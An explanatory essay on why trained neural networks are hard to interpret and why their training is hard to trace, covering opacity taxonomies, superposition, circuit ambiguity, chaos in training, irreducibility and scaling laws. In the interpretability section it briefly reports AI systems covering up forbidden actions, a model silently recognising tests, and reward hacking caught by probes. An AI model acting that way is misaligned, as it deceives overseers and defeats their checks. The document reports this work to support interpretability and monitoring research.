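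Continuity and nonlinearity do not explain why trained networks are hard to understand, because simpler models have these properties too. Naive Bayes calculates with continuous probabilities, and decision trees are nonlinear. People also cope with nonlinear rules in daily life, such as income tax rates that change at a threshold. Instrumentality does not explain the difficulty either. An internal value in a network is a mixture of other values, but so is mass if one calculates it as volume times density, and a small tree that branches on mass is no harder to read than one that branches on volume.

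Size alone, by contrast, can make a model inference-opaque. A naive Bayes model might classify a 50-word film review as positive because four favourable words outweigh two unfavourable ones. As reviews get longer, the lists of words on each side grow until nobody can hold them in mind. There may be no short list that decides the verdict, because it can depend on many words that each contribute a little. Nobody could follow a decision tree with a million branches either. But size alone does not make a model training-opaque, since each number in a gigantic naive Bayes model is still a simple statistic that anyone could recalculate from the data.

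Incrementality, by contrast, makes no difference to inference-opacity, since two identical networks are equally hard to read however they were trained. But the final weights of even a tiny network can depend on the order of thousands or millions of examples, and developers often don't record that order. Søgaard concludes that incrementality is sufficient for training-opacity unless the algorithm always produces the same result regardless of the order of the examples. ID5R, which updates a decision tree one example at a time, does this.

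The toy network with a single weight complicates this conclusion. It learns incrementally and has no such guarantee, yet anyone who knows that it started at 0 and trained on 2 and then 4 can say exactly how its weight became 2.5. Søgaard accepts that a network's past is inaccessible when its training history is missing, but not when somebody has kept it. Even a well-documented run is hard to explain, partly because there is so much history. For $n$ weights and $m$ batches, he estimates that a full summary would have to cover at least $m \times n^2$ interactions, which is $10^{18}$ for a million weights and a million batches.

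He also points out that the alternative to an opaque network is often a person. For example, a doctor who happens to have seen sleep apnoea only in patients with bushy eyebrows may be diagnosing by eyebrows without realising it. Nobody can print out her reasoning, and the cases that shaped her judgement are mostly lost, whereas a developer can print out every calculation in a network and choose to keep its training history.

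### Size in combination with other properties

Søgaard tests the properties separately, which invites the objection that a deep network has all of them at once. He replies that many networks lack at least one of the five. Some omit nonlinear functions, and others restrict their weights to two values. He adds that other methods can also be large, instrumental and incremental. One example is online random forests, collections of decision trees that keep updating as data arrive. People usually regard these forests as transparent in use. Søgaard has found no small model in the literature that is inference-opaque, and he proposes as a "bold empirical hypothesis" that none exists. He concedes that he has no proof that size is the only source of inference opacity.

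This reply shows that a model can be opaque without having all of these properties, but size could still add more opacity in a nonlinear model than in a linear one. In a large linear model, raising one feature always has the same effect on the score, so a patient reader can learn the model one weight at a time. In a nonlinear network, the effect of one feature may depend on all the others. With 20 yes-or-no features, a linear model needs 20 weights, but a reader of an arbitrary nonlinear model might have to consider more than a million combinations.

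The philosopher John Zerilli draws a similar distinction. He considers a large linear model intelligible even when it is too big to take in all at once, because a person can inspect it piece by piece. Søgaard answers with a small nonlinear rule that anybody can follow: report "confident" if a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. This example shows that nonlinearity alone doesn't make a model unintelligible, but not that a large nonlinear model is as easy to inspect as a large linear one.

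Other philosophers divide opacity differently. Florian Boge separates opacity about how a network changes in response to data (how-opacity) from opacity about what it has learned (what-opacity), and claims that what-opacity is unique to deep networks. Søgaard notes that if Boge is right, what-opacity cannot be quite the same as inference-opacity, which people also attribute to older methods. Kathleen Creel distinguishes opacity in the algorithm, in the software that implements it, and in a particular run on specific hardware. Both of Søgaard's kinds belong to the algorithm, but anyone rerunning a training process also has to deal with the software and hardware.

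### Features that share neurons

People usually make sense of a large system by breaking it into parts. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) describes how this works in biology and neuroscience, and argues that it can also work for networks. Researchers split the system into components, work out what each one does, and then try to rebuild the system's behaviour from what they have learned. The obvious component of a network is the neuron, a unit that combines its inputs into a single number, called its activation, but Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

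The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share them. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, describe the result as single units that respond to mixtures of unrelated patterns. A small example shows how sharing can work. Let two neurons represent three features of a text by these pairs of activations:

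$$\text{French}=(1,\,0)\qquad \text{legal}=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)\qquad \text{sarcastic}=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

To test for a feature, a later part of the network multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's pair and adds the two products. If French is the only feature present, the test for French gives 1 and the other two tests give −½, so the network can treat those features as absent. For a French legal text, the activations add up to $(\frac12, \frac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The tests give ½ for French, ½ for legal and −1 for sarcastic, so the network still detects the right features, but with a weaker signal. If all three are present, the activations cancel to zero and the information is lost. Sharing therefore works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

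A researcher watching one neuron may be unable to tell what its activation means. An activation of ½ in the first neuron could mean a French legal text or a text that is only half French. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a more extreme case, in which Anthropic's researchers trained a very small network to remember 400 features with only 30 neurons.

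Researchers responded with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. The researcher chooses the length of the list. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* compares this choice to a knob, with a short list giving a coarse view that is easier to understand and a long one revealing subtler properties. The method can produce much more readable parts, but it doesn't determine how many parts the network has.

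Recent results suggest that the problem with neurons was overstated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and used neurons directly to trace how the model produces a behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, focus on what a neuron contributes as well as what makes it fire. Each neuron adds one fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the model's running internal state, and they report that it rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once. A forum post by testingthewaters (2026), *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, relays similar findings from the interpretability company Goodfire, including that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised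 its loss by only 2.9%. The post adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether such techniques work on models with unpublished designs.

Most neurons may have a clear role, but Shone and Dunlap found that models implement facts in a distributed, though interpretable, way. A dictionary of what each neuron does would also not show which of its many entries matter for a given answer, or how they interact.

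### The cost of finding the best explanation

Finding the entries that matter is a search problem, and some versions of it are provably hard. Take a network $f$ whose inputs are yes-or-no features, and an input $x$. A set of features $S$ is sufficient for the output if fixing those features at their present values guarantees the same output whatever the others are:

$$f(z)=f(x)\quad\text{for every input } z \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on } S$$

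"Your income and repayment record were enough" was an explanation of this kind, and the smallest sufficient set gives the shortest one. But unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can find a smallest sufficient set for every network and input in time polynomial in the network's size.

The proof turns satisfiability, a famously hard problem, into a search for an explanation. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of yes and no to a logical formula's variables makes it true. It is easy to build a network that computes a given formula, with one neuron for each AND, OR or NOT. If the network outputs "yes" when every variable is "no", the formula is satisfiable. If it outputs "no", the next step is to find a smallest sufficient set for that output. If that set is empty, the output is "no" for every input, so the formula can never be true. Otherwise, some other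 input produces "yes", and the formula is satisfiable. A fast method for finding shortest explanations would therefore solve satisfiability quickly, which would mean that P = NP.

Checking an explanation can be just as hard. In interpretability, a circuit is a part of a network that researchers propose is responsible for some behaviour. For example, a network could output "yes" if its first input is "yes" or if a formula is true of its remaining inputs. The proposal that the path from the first input to the output is the whole circuit is right for every possible input only if the formula can never be true, so confirming it means solving satisfiability again.

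*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) applied this style of analysis to interpretability and described its results as mostly theoretical. Federico Adolfi and colleagues have since extended it to the discovery of circuits. These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast on every network, including networks built to encode a difficult formula, but they don't show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. For the lender whose score is a simple sum, the smallest sufficient set is easy to find by fixing the features that could otherwise lower the score the most, until the rest can no longer change the decision. An engineer may also be content with an explanation that is slightly longer than necessary, or one that holds for 10,000 test cases but has no guarantee beyond them. Researchers are still working on stronger assurances, and *Formal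 Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about discovering circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

Repeating a network's calculation or a training step is still fairly easy, because the computation required grows only in proportion to the number of connections. Searching for a short description that holds across a huge number of possible inputs takes much more computation.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

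Even when a network is small enough to search exhaustively, researchers may not be able to narrow its possible explanations down to one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, with only 18 connections between neurons. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". These two always give the same answer but reach it through different intermediate steps, so it seems reasonable to ask which one the network uses.

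The team searched in both directions. Starting from the network, they listed the possible circuits and ran each one with everything else deleted. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they then looked for ways to read every neuron as a logical operation consistent with its activations. They found 45,543 such readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

Researchers started with an algorithm and searched a trained network for groups of neurons that could hold the algorithm's intermediate values. They tested each candidate placement by changing the activations and checking whether the output changed as it would if the network were running the algorithm. They tried only two of the 56 algorithms that their method lists for a network of that depth, and found 159 placements that passed the test perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm.

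Larger networks had more explanations. As the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the number found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one reading of its circuits. The counts starting from circuits are too low because the team had to skip the circuits that included most of the network.

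The numbers may be so high partly because XOR is such a simple task. It has only four possible combinations of inputs, which provide little evidence to tell one algorithm from another. When the team trained one network to compute several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell as they added operations, up to about four, after which there was no clear trend. Language models perform many more tasks, which might reduce the number of explanations, but they are also much larger, which might increase it. The team did one test on a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced their part of the calculation, and any of these could be joined to the unchanged earlier layers to form a circuit for the whole network.

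A more serious doubt is whether the standard of success is strict enough. A circuit that can compute XOR after everything else has been deleted does not necessarily produce the answer in the intact network. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation. The problem also arises outside toy networks. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), researchers can find several distinct circuits for the same behaviour of a language model, depending on how they carry out the analysis.

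These results give some reason to doubt Søgaard's hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque. An expert could work through the XOR network's arithmetic on paper, yet could not say which algorithm it implements. Whether that makes the network opaque depends on what counts as explaining its output. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists accept a similar ambiguity in classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. An engineer who only wants to predict and control a model may not mind having several good explanations, but an investigator who says that a model made a decision by one route and not another needs evidence that excludes the other route. The ambiguity is in how the computation is described, though, because the weights and input still determine every activation.

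Some explanations avoid the choice between circuits. Rabiza, in *Topological explanations of deep neural networks* (2026), doubts that decomposition will scale to large networks, where the behaviour of each part can depend on a huge number of interactions. He proposes explaining some facts by the overall shape of the network or its data. In one example, a network must separate points near the middle of a line from points towards both ends. A network with a single hidden neuron whose activation always rises with the input cannot do this, because the neuron keeps the points in order. The middle group stays between the two outer groups, so no single cut-off can separate it from both. A network with two hidden neurons can do it, because one can switch on just before the middle group and the other just after it. This reasoning explains why every one-neuron network of this kind fails, without referring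 to any weights. It is much less clear how to explain a particular answer from a language model in this way.

### What interpretability can do in 2026

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced a pivot from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where it can measure its progress, in a post titled *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The Anthropic team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. A complete account proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months.

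Lindsey gives other reasons for the change. Anthropic's newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their output reveals less of it. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to find out why. Investigators often want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in the situation drove its decision. They can sometimes answer these questions without understanding the rest of the network.

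In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would achieve. They traced the drop to an interaction between features that detect harm and features involved in refusal, which reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Turning down a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. This is strong evidence that the feature matters, because changing it changed the behaviour as predicted. However, the incomplete recovery suggests that something else also contributes, and the team presented the explanation, which covers one behaviour in one model, as preliminary.

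Other methods translate a model's internal state into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns a set of activations into a written description, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Leaving out too much makes the reconstruction worse, so training favors descriptions that contain useful information. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The team confirmed these findings with independent methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents given the descriptions did better than those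 using the comparison methods, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truth, so a fluent description can be wrong. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, notes that the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer of the network they come from. In some examples, editing a description changed the model's output accordingly, which shows that parts of the text capture something the model uses. A simpler technique, the Jacobian lens, reads out individual concepts from a model's intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by discarding noisy data and found that the new version picks up the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

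Detecting that something is happening is enough for some purposes. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models engage in reward hacking, which means earning a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The company built probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to catch this as it happens. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons selected without extra training usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword searches. The same neurons were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider such tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

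Shone and Dunlap also looked inside models that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so even a fully verified record of that training would not show that the knowledge was gone.

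## Why the course of training is hard to predict and explain

Søgaard traced training-opacity to the long series of small updates that produces a network's weights. Stein and Raidl examine why such a series is so hard to follow. They use a broader term, learning opacity, for people's failure to understand how the weights change during training. This includes the exact path of each weight and coarser matters, such as how quickly training settles down or why some networks suddenly do well on new examples long after memorising the old ones (grokking). Scientists have similar trouble understanding the weather and animal populations, and Stein and Raidl apply concepts used for those systems to training, treating the data as its environment. Like many natural systems, training is sensitive to its starting conditions and environment, and it contains feedback.

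### Sensitivity to the starting weights

A population model called the logistic map shows how a small difference can grow. Let $x_n$ be the size of a population in generation $n$, as a fraction of the largest possible size. With a growth rate of 4, the next generation is

$$x_{n+1} = 4\,x_n(1-x_n)$$

A population that starts at 0.51 is at 0.530 after ten generations, while one that starts at 0.52 is at 0.996. The gap between them shrinks to 0.0012 in the first generation, then roughly quadruples in each of the next three. By the sixth generation it is 0.56, more than half the full range.

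In weather forecasting, such growth limits prediction because nobody can measure the atmosphere exactly. It also makes weather models hard to test, since either the model or the measurements may cause a forecast to fail. Neither problem arises in training, because a developer knows every initial weight to the last digit and has the exact rule for updating them. Yet Stein and Raidl stress that this full access does not remove learning opacity.

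Stein and Raidl's evidence concerns the initialization strategy, the probability distribution from which developers draw a network's first weights. In experiments that Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published in 2010, strategies that differed only in their parameters led to error rates up to 12 percentage points apart. Kaiming He and colleagues reported in 2015 that a network learned with one strategy and failed to learn with another. Stein and Raidl concede that one can dispute whether these changes are small. A new distribution changes every weight at once. They also think that the strategy matters more than the exact values drawn from it. That seems right for performance, but the exact values help determine which network training produces.

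In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) showed this with small image-recognition networks. They copied a network at a chosen point in training, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both on the same batches in the same order, with every other source of randomness removed. When they made no change, the copies ended up identical, so any final difference between them came from the change to the weights.

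The team needed a way to tell whether two trained networks had reached the same solution. A toy network with two weights shows how their measure works. Let its output be the product $w_1w_2$ and the wanted output be 1. With the same loss as before and a learning rate of 0.5, each step changes both weights at once:

$$w_1 \leftarrow w_1 + 0.5\,w_2(1-w_1w_2) \qquad w_2 \leftarrow w_2 + 0.5\,w_1(1-w_1w_2)$$

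Training moves both weights to 1 if they start at 0.01, and to −1 if they start at −0.01. Both solutions give an output of 1 and a loss of zero. But halfway between them both weights are 0, so the output is 0 and the loss is ½. This rise in loss on the straight line between two networks is called a loss barrier. A high barrier means the networks have settled in separate valleys of the loss landscape.

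At the start of training, a change 0.01% as large as the initial weights reliably led to a high barrier. So did changing a single weight, which disturbed the network less than ordinary hardware noise does. After only 0.5% of training, about 125 of 25,000 steps in the standard setting, the same changes had much less effect. Halfway through training, a change had to be about a tenth as large as the initial weights to produce a barrier.

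The two solutions of the toy network differ only in sign and compute the same thing. Real networks could differ just as trivially, because swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves the output unchanged. Kwok and colleagues tried to undo any such swaps, but the barriers remained, and the networks' internal activations differed too. The runs therefore seem to have learned different functions, although a better method of matching neurons might still lower the barriers. The networks were about equally good at the task, with accuracy on new images between 88% and 90% in every setting.

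The comparison with chaos is imperfect. Simple theories of chaotic systems predict that the distance between the two copies would grow exponentially, but it did not. Pretrained networks were also orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialized ones, which fits with the early fading. However, on some language tasks, models with more pretraining were more sensitive during fine-tuning.

Sometimes the random seed determines whether training works. For *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026), researchers mixed noise into the training text of language models and counted the runs in which the loss rose sharply and stayed high. In one set of four runs that differed only in their seed, two failed this way and two remained stable. On clean text, none of 20 seeds failed at any model size. The researchers report each setting's failure rate over 20 seeds,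 which helps predict how often runs will fail but doesn't settle whether a particular run will.

Training can be unstable even when it produces good scores. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) compared three methods for teaching a simulated robot to run. After all three had reached similar scores, the researchers briefly raised the learning rate. Training with one method never recovered, while training with the other two remained stable.

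### Feedback between the weights

In the two-weight network, the path of one weight can't be explained without the other. If both weights start at exactly 0, neither ever moves. If $w_1$ starts at 0.1 and $w_2$ at 0, only $w_2$ moves in the first step, and $w_1$ can move only after that. In a real network, the slope for one weight can depend on billions of others, which are all changing too. Stein and Raidl describe this as feedback, since individual weights affect the gradient, which then changes those weights. They compare it to predators and prey, where every successful hunt reduces the number of prey and so affects later hunts.

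Feedback often prevents scientists from finding a formula for the behaviour of a system's parts, so they simulate the system instead. Researchers who study training can watch the real process, but they have no tractable theory of how the individual weights of a realistic network change, so they have to generalise from experiments. Stein and Raidl cite a 2024 critique by Moritz Herrmann and colleagues, who found that such experiments often favour the result the researchers want to show, and that researchers often overstate the reliability of their statistical tests. Some published results could not be reproduced.

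Feedback can be only part of the explanation. The network with one weight also has feedback, because the slope $w-y$ depends on the weight it changes, yet the weight's path follows a simple formula. The second network is harder to analyse because its weights multiply each other, which makes the update nonlinear. Nonlinearity also helps explain why feedback is so hard to analyse, although Stein and Raidl treat it mainly as a source of sensitivity to starting conditions.

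### Sensitivity to the data

Training must depend on the data for the network to learn, but it is hard to foresee how. In a 2009 experiment that Stein and Raidl describe, Bengio and colleagues taught a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. Starting with squares, circles and equilateral triangles before moving on to more varied shapes affected how well the network did on new images, as did the timing of the switch.

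Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang altered a single training image so slightly that a person could not see the change, and the resulting network gave different answers for 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl conclude, correctly, that people sometimes cannot tell what effect training data will have by looking at it. But Koh and Liang designed the alteration to change the answers, so people may be able to produce an effect deliberately even when they cannot see it in the data. Stein and Raidl count control as part of understanding.

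Stein and Raidl infer that learning opacity comes from the structure of learning, not from limited access or limited minds. They add that some of it may be irreducible, because removing the properties that cause it would change how networks learn. Their point about access is convincing, but their point about minds is less so, because their test is whether a person can anticipate results without exact calculation, which depends partly on the person. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, notes that beings who could run a few thousand steps of a simulation almost instantly in their heads would probably not be surprised by the same outcomes as people are. The sensitivity can also be reduced without preventing learning. Kwok and colleagues found that a wider, shallower network and a slower rise in the learning rate each made training more stable at the same accuracy, although even the two together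 did not remove the sensitivity at the start.

### Whether the past helps to predict the future

If the toy network's single weight is now 1 and the next datum is 4, the next weight will be 2.5, regardless of how the weight came to be 1. In principle, any network's next state can be determined without knowing its history, because the training function takes only the current model state and the next batch as inputs. But nobody can work out the consequences by looking at millions of numbers, so a record of earlier training might still help with prediction.

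In *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) studied this question in small networks. Each network trained on 12 short tasks and then on a common task. At four points during the common task, the researchers trained a copy on something new for 100 updates and measured how much its loss fell. They then tried to predict that drop from 748 features, mostly measurements of the current network, with and without a compact summary of the network's history. They had decided beforehand that the history would count as useful only if it reduced the prediction error by at least 10%.

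It increased the error by 21.4%, with a 90% interval from a 91.9% increase to an 8.1% decrease. One likely reason is overfitting, as the predictors were trained on only 24 histories. A simpler summary of the history made almost no difference. The test used six networks, and reliably detecting a gain of 10% would take about 200 networks or more. The result therefore rules out a large benefit in this setting but provides little evidence about small ones.

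Hofmann and Mäder also tried to forecast the final error of 1,560 runs, each lasting up to 240 passes through the data. After 12 passes, a forecast based on a run's history was 30.3% more accurate than using the current error as the forecast, but after 48 passes it was no better. They suggest that history helps only while the outcome is still hard to predict from the current state, though they formed this view after seeing the results and make no claims about large models.

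The study also suggests that a network's present state may not reveal its past. In six of the networks, the researchers periodically reset the least active neurons. Their test clearly detected a reset immediately afterwards, but not 100 or 200 updates later. A weak signal reappeared after 300 updates, which they could not explain. The test was otherwise sensitive, but another might have found traces that it missed.

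### Computational irreducibility

Ziesche and Yampolskiy use the difficulty of prediction as a test of identity. They argue that two AIs at different times are the same if the later one "cannot be produced by any shortcut" and has to be computed from the earlier one. The test applies computational irreducibility, a concept from the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram.

Wolfram developed the concept of computational irreducibility for cellular automata, such as rows of black and white cells that change in steps. In the simplest kind, each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 254, a cell turns black if any of these three cells is black. A single black cell therefore grows into a block $2n+1$ cells wide after $n$ steps, and we can calculate this width without tracing the steps. Rule 30 is just as short, but its pattern looks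 random, and there seems to be no way to find a distant row without working through the earlier ones. Wolfram wrote in *A New Kind of Science* (2002) that predicting an irreducible system takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself".

Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose assigning a number to every possible AI and matching the numbers to states of cellular automata. They then write that two states belong to the same AI only if the later one can be reached "without performing intermediate state computations". Read literally, this requires a shortcut, which irreducibility rules out. They presumably intended their first wording.

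The network with one weight fails even that version of the test. Its final weight is $\frac{1}{4}y_1+\frac{1}{2}y_2$, so anyone can get from the data 2 and 4 to the result 2.5 without computing the intermediate weight of 1. If the network trains on the same datum $y$ over and over again, the shortcut saves far more work:

$$w_n = y + \frac{w_0-y}{2^n}$$

This gives the weight after a million steps almost as easily as after one. Wolfram points out that one can always construct some formula for a process's outcome, and that the process is reducible only if the formula is simple and easy to evaluate. These formulas clearly meet that condition. But when a computer actually trains the network on 2 and then 4, the weight goes from 0 to 1 to 2.5, and each value causes the next. The first and last states therefore belong to the same AI by Ziesche and Yampolskiy's definition, but not by their test.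 The definition gives the better answer, because a formula that nobody used cannot change what caused the weight.

Sensitivity to starting conditions does not make a process irreducible either. The logistic map above has an exact formula,

$$x_n=\sin^2\!\left(2^n\arcsin\sqrt{x_0}\right)$$

which gives any generation directly. It still requires a very precise starting value, because the factor $2^n$ magnifies every error. The butterfly experiments therefore show that small changes matter in training, but not that training has no shortcuts.

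Copying is another problem for the test. A training run may take two months, but anyone with access to the final file can duplicate it in minutes. If copying counts as a shortcut, every saved model fails the test. If it does not, the test concerns the training rule in general and cannot show that a particular file came from a particular run. If nobody could have found a certain state without roughly the full computation, irreducibility would at best show that somebody did about that much work, not that the person who now has the file did it.

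### Proving that no shortcut exists

A verifier can show that a computation ran by recomputing its recorded steps one at a time. But showing that the computation has no shortcut requires ruling out every possible faster program, including programs based on mathematics that nobody has discovered yet.

Failing to find a shortcut for predicting a process is poor evidence that none exists. Langton's ant is a simulated ant on a grid of black and white squares. It turns right on black squares and left on white ones, and changes the colour of each square as it leaves. For about 10,000 steps its path looks random. Then it starts repeating a 104-step pattern that carries it away in a straight line, after which its position is easy to predict. According to Zwirn, nobody can foresee this from the rules without running the simulation.

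Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, proposed a formal definition of irreducibility and proved that no calculation of an irreducible system's $n$th state can be faster than the simulation itself. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, separated two conditions that an irreducible process must meet. No route to the result can be faster than simulating each step, and every route must pass through nearly the same intermediate results. Multiplying the numbers from 1 to 5 illustrates the difference. One can go step by step through 2, 6 and 24 to reach 120, or calculate $(5\times2)\times(4\times3)=10\times12$. The second route takes just as many multiplications but never produces 6 or 24.

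These definitions apply to rules that can run for any number of steps. They do not apply to a single finished state, because a program can store that state and print it immediately. Zwirn reported that, as of 2023, mathematicians had not proved that any computationally irreducible function exists. The unproven candidates included Rule 110, a favourite among cellular automata.

Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem adds a further obstacle. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) explains that some problems have no best algorithm, because for any program that solves them, a significantly faster one exists. Zwirn considers these problems artificial, and training may well not be one of them. Mathematicians have been unable to establish irreducibility even for simple automata, but a verifier can check a model's history without knowing whether there was a faster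 way to compute it.

### The predictable features of training

A process may be hard to predict in detail and still have predictable features. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, cited by Zwirn, found that some apparently irreducible automata become predictable if one ignores the fine detail. This approach also works for training, though apparently not for Rule 30.

The best-known examples are scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the amount of computation used in training. For one series of models, Microsoft's researchers fitted

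$$L(C)=0.696+0.428\left(\frac{C}{10^{22}}\right)^{-0.177}$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations. Ten times as much computation cuts the second term by about a third, so the predicted loss falls from 1.124 at $10^{22}$ operations to 0.981 at $10^{23}$.

Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, extended such predictions from the final loss to the whole course of training. From training runs of models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion weights, they forecast the entire loss curve of a model with 7 billion weights to within 0.5%. They also tested the method on the largest model in Microsoft's series, with 2.8 trillion weights. They predicted its losses with an average error of 0.34%, using Microsoft's formula, the curves of the smaller models and the first 3 of the large model's 95 checkpoints. The large model had already finished training, so this was a test on withheld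 measurements, not an advance forecast.

The method requires models of different sizes to be trained by the same recipe. For example, they must train on the same amount of data per weight, and the learning rate must follow a schedule of the same shape. Their loss curves then nearly coincide after rescaling. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) found that, for much of training, these curves can differ less from each other than the curves of one model trained with different random seeds. This regularity can help detect faults in training. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) reports that the rescaled curve of a model with 1.8 billion weights drifted from the expected one well before the loss itself began to rise, which revealed a numerical fault in the run.

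Bu and colleagues derive the shape of the shared curve from the theory of much simpler optimization problems, so training has a usable theory at this level. This is compatible with Stein and Raidl's account of feedback. Biologists can write equations for the numbers of predators and prey but not for each hunt, and Stein and Raidl think that finding the right level of detail could also help researchers understand training.

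Loss is an average over many predictions, so it is a poor guide to particular behaviours. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models trained on the same mix of data tend to have similar capabilities when they reach the same loss, but the relationship between loss and capability is not always predictable. It is not even always monotonic, so a model can get worse at some task while its loss improves.

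Bu and colleagues can also forecast some test scores and the overall size of the weights, but neither determines the individual weights. In the two-weight network, the solutions at 1 and −1 have the same loss and overall size, so even perfect forecasts of both would not reveal which solution training will reach. For the same reason, a loss curve that matches the forecast is weak evidence that a declared run took place. A run with another seed or data order would probably match about as well, and a dishonest developer could calculate a plausible curve from the formula without training a model.

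## What finished weights reveal about their origin

Sometimes the only evidence of a model's past is the model itself. An investigator then has to reason backwards from the finished weights, or from the model's outputs if the weights are secret. This cannot establish the model's history with certainty, because different histories can produce exactly the same model. But most of the alternative histories are improbable enough to ignore safely, and researchers can often show with great confidence that two models are related.

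### Different histories with the same result

The toy network with one weight shows why a state does not determine its history. Suppose someone finds the weight at 2.5 and knows that it started at 0 and went through two steps with a learning rate of 0.5. All they can infer about the two data is that

$$\tfrac14 y_1+\tfrac12 y_2=2.5$$

Training on 2 and then 4 satisfies this equation, as do 0 and then 5, 10 and then 0, and infinitely many other pairs. Someone who doesn't know the starting weight or the number of steps can infer even less.

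Training in batches obscures more of the history. If a step uses two data points at once, the update depends only on their average, so the batches {2, 4}, {3, 3} and {−10, 16} all move the weight to the same value. In a large network, two batches have the same effect only if their average slopes agree for every weight, which is a much stricter condition, though nothing rules it out in principle.

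Søgaard points out that a network with the same weights as a trained one might never have been trained. Developers draw the initial weights at random, so they could in principle draw exactly the numbers that another network reached through training. The two networks would be identical, although one had never processed any data. The weights alone are therefore not strict proof that any training took place. The chance of such a draw is extremely small, however, because a network with a million weights, each stored in 16 bits, has about $10^{4{,}800{,}000}$ possible states.

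### Reordering the neurons

Two weight files can also look different and still compute the same function. Take a small network with two hidden neurons, each of which outputs zero whenever its result would be negative:

$$f(x)=3\max(0,\,2x)+5\max(0,\,x-1)$$

If a layer has two neurons with weights 2, 0, 3 and 1, −1, 5, swapping the neurons along with their connections only changes the order in which their contributions are added. The output stays the same for every input, but the file now lists the weights as 1, −1, 5, 2, 0, 3. A layer with ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings, so anyone who compares two files weight by weight may see no resemblance between a model and a reordered copy of it.

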